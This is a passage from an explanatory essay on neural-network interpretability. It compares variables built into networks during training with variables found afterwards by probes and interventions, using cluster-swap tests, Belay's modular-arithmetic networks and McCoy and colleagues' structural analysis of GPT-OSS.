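Another test replaced activations with ones from other sequences. Swaps between clusters changed the output more than swaps within a cluster, by 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium and 0.002 in the hard. This is weaker evidence for states than it may seem, because the algorithm groups similar activations together. A replacement from the same cluster will usually be closer to the original, even if the network's representation is a continuum with no states.

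Abdullah X concludes that the experiments provide no support for literal discrete states inside the networks. The task doesn't require such states. Even in the easy version, the best possible guess at the current state from the earlier symbols is right only 56% of the time. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and committing to one would discard the probabilities of the other three. Forcing these networks to pass information through a single code with four values would add a variable that ordinary training doesn't produce, and might well make their predictions worse.

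Linear probes on the trained networks explained between 78% and 93% of the variance in those probabilities. Here too, training made little difference. Probes on the untrained networks were about as accurate, and so were predictions made directly from the last four symbols.

Architecture probably matters too. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that recurrent networks trained on counting tasks develop number variables and that shallow transformers don't. A recurrent network has to carry a running count from step to step, while a transformer can recompute the count from the whole sequence whenever it needs it. A variable found in one kind of network may therefore be absent from another that does the same task.

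### Trained on the steps or only on the answer

The most direct comparison puts an imposed variable and its possible natural counterpart on the same problem. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, gave networks four numbers from 0 to 15, called a, b, c and d, and had them compute

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16,

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16,

answer = z₃ mod 8,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, z₂ is 4. Then 5 × 4 + 1 is 21, so z₃ is 5, and the answer is 5.

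In the engineered networks, the first part outputs one of 16 codes for z₂. The second part receives only that code and d, and outputs one of 16 codes for z₃. The final layer receives only z₃. The networks learned from the correct values of z₂ and z₃ as well as from the answers. Belay built five versions from simple feed-forward layers and three from transformers.

Intervening on z₂ had the predicted effect in all eight networks. Replacing 4 with 12 in the example gives 5 × 12 + 1 = 61, so z₃ becomes 13 and the answer is still 5. Other replacements changed the answer. The wiring guarantees that the answer can depend on a, b and c only through z₂, so these tests mainly confirm that the second part learned the right arithmetic. Each network was tested on 28,672 intervention cases, but the second part has only 16 × 16 = 256 possible inputs, so most cases repeated an input already tested.

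Belay also trained three transformers of almost the same size on the answers alone, with no codes for z₂ or z₃. Each solved all 4,096 new problems. He then trained linear probes on the activations of one of them, at five token positions after each of its four layers. The table shows the best result from the 20 locations and the accuracy threshold he had set in advance.

| What the probe had to identify | Guessing | Best probe | Required |
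|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ | 6.25% | 23.80% | 70% |
| z₂ mod 8 | 12.5% | 45.54% | 90% |
| which of the two values of z₂ with the same remainder mod 8 | 50% | 50.39% | 75% |

No location met the requirements, so Belay did not intervene on this network or probe the other two. He describes the result as limited to one model, one type of probe and the chosen locations.

Two of the three rows are less surprising given the arithmetic of the task. The answer depends on z₂ only through its remainder after division by 8, so replacing 4 with 12 left it unchanged. Training on answers doesn't require a network to distinguish 4 from 12, and the last row suggests that this one didn't. If it had represented z₂ mod 8 perfectly and nothing more, a probe for the full value would have had to guess between two candidates each time and could have been right only 50% of the time. A network that kept only what the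 task needs therefore couldn't have met the 70% requirement. The best score for the full value, 23.80%, is close to half of 45.54%, as you'd expect if the probe could partly identify the remainder and had to guess the rest.

The middle row is the most informative. The probe's 45.54% accuracy is much better than guessing but far too low for a person to rely on. The network may hold z₂ mod 8 in a form that a linear probe can't fully read, or spread it over several tokens. It may also never compute z₂ mod 8, since a network could add 5c and d first, then bring in a and b, and reach the right answer without forming z₂.

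The imposed version added a step here that people can read and change. It didn't improve accuracy, since the ordinary networks were already perfect. Even in the engineered networks, the answer depends on only three of the four bits needed to specify one of z₂'s 16 values. The fourth bit affects z₃ but not the answer. Belay included it deliberately because he wanted to mark generated text with evidence of which internal path a network had taken when both paths gave the same answer. An ordinary network would not have needed that distinction to produce the answer.

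### Finding a variable and building one

Even where a counterpart exists, it may be harder to use than a built-in variable. To change z₂ in an engineered network, you replace one code in one known place. To change a word's role in GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues had to edit the vectors of many tokens at every layer, because each token also carries information about the ones before it. When they edited only the word's own vectors, replacing one word or number with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position worked much less often. Information about a word's identity stays mostly in that word's vectors, while information about sentence structure is spread across many tokens.

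The structure is also approximate. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a complicated sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS computes for the full stop at its end. Given vectors from the middle layer, the network reproduced 71% of sentences exactly. Given the formula's version of those vectors, it reproduced 96%, although it had never trained on such vectors. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS follows the symbolic format imprecisely and that the formula gives a cleaner version. This is plausible, but the cleaner format may not account for the whole gain, because the formula is computed from the words of the sentence and can also restore words that the model's vector had lost.

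The structure a network learns in training may not extend to combinations it has not seen. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that convert sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject during training, those networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. This is puzzling if networks represent words and positions separately. One explanation the researchers suggest is that training arranges the vectors neatly only for familiar combinations. A built-in structure can avoid this problem if the part that reads it is also fixed in advance. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's Python functions work for any digits, including combinations that never occurred in training.

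The structure might also belong to the analyst's map rather than to the network, since a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. The formula used by McCoy and colleagues is much more restricted, and they tested it on combinations it had not been fitted to. For example, they fitted it without any list that had C in third place, and then gave it such lists. If the network worked like a lookup table, with an unrelated vector for each combination of letter and place, the formula could not predict the missing vectors. For a list with three unfamiliar combinations, the best strategy would then be to put the three leftover letters in the three empty places at random, which is right one time in six. The formula did much better than this for nearly every network, which is good evidence against a lookup table, although the arithmetic task in GPT-OSS was one of the exceptions.

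A good fit doesn't show that the analyst chose the right roles. A network that represents only a letter's position from the left would fit a scheme that counts from both ends equally well, because the formula can ignore the extra information. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they set out to learn how networks represent structure that the researchers already had a good idea of. Their method therefore starts from an ontology, as the others do. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and a labelled set of stories. Abdullah X told the clustering algorithm how many states to find and used true labels to match them. A successful search suggests that the designer didn't need to impose the ontology during training, but somebody still had to specify it and provide examples.

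A failed search is harder to interpret, because the analyst may have looked for the wrong variable. Belay's answer-only networks would be a good test case, since they are small and their task is fully understood. Searching for z₂ mod 8 across several tokens at once, and for partial sums such as 5c + d, would help distinguish a variable the network stores in an awkward form from one it never computes. If the search found a candidate, changing it and checking the answer would show whether the network uses it.
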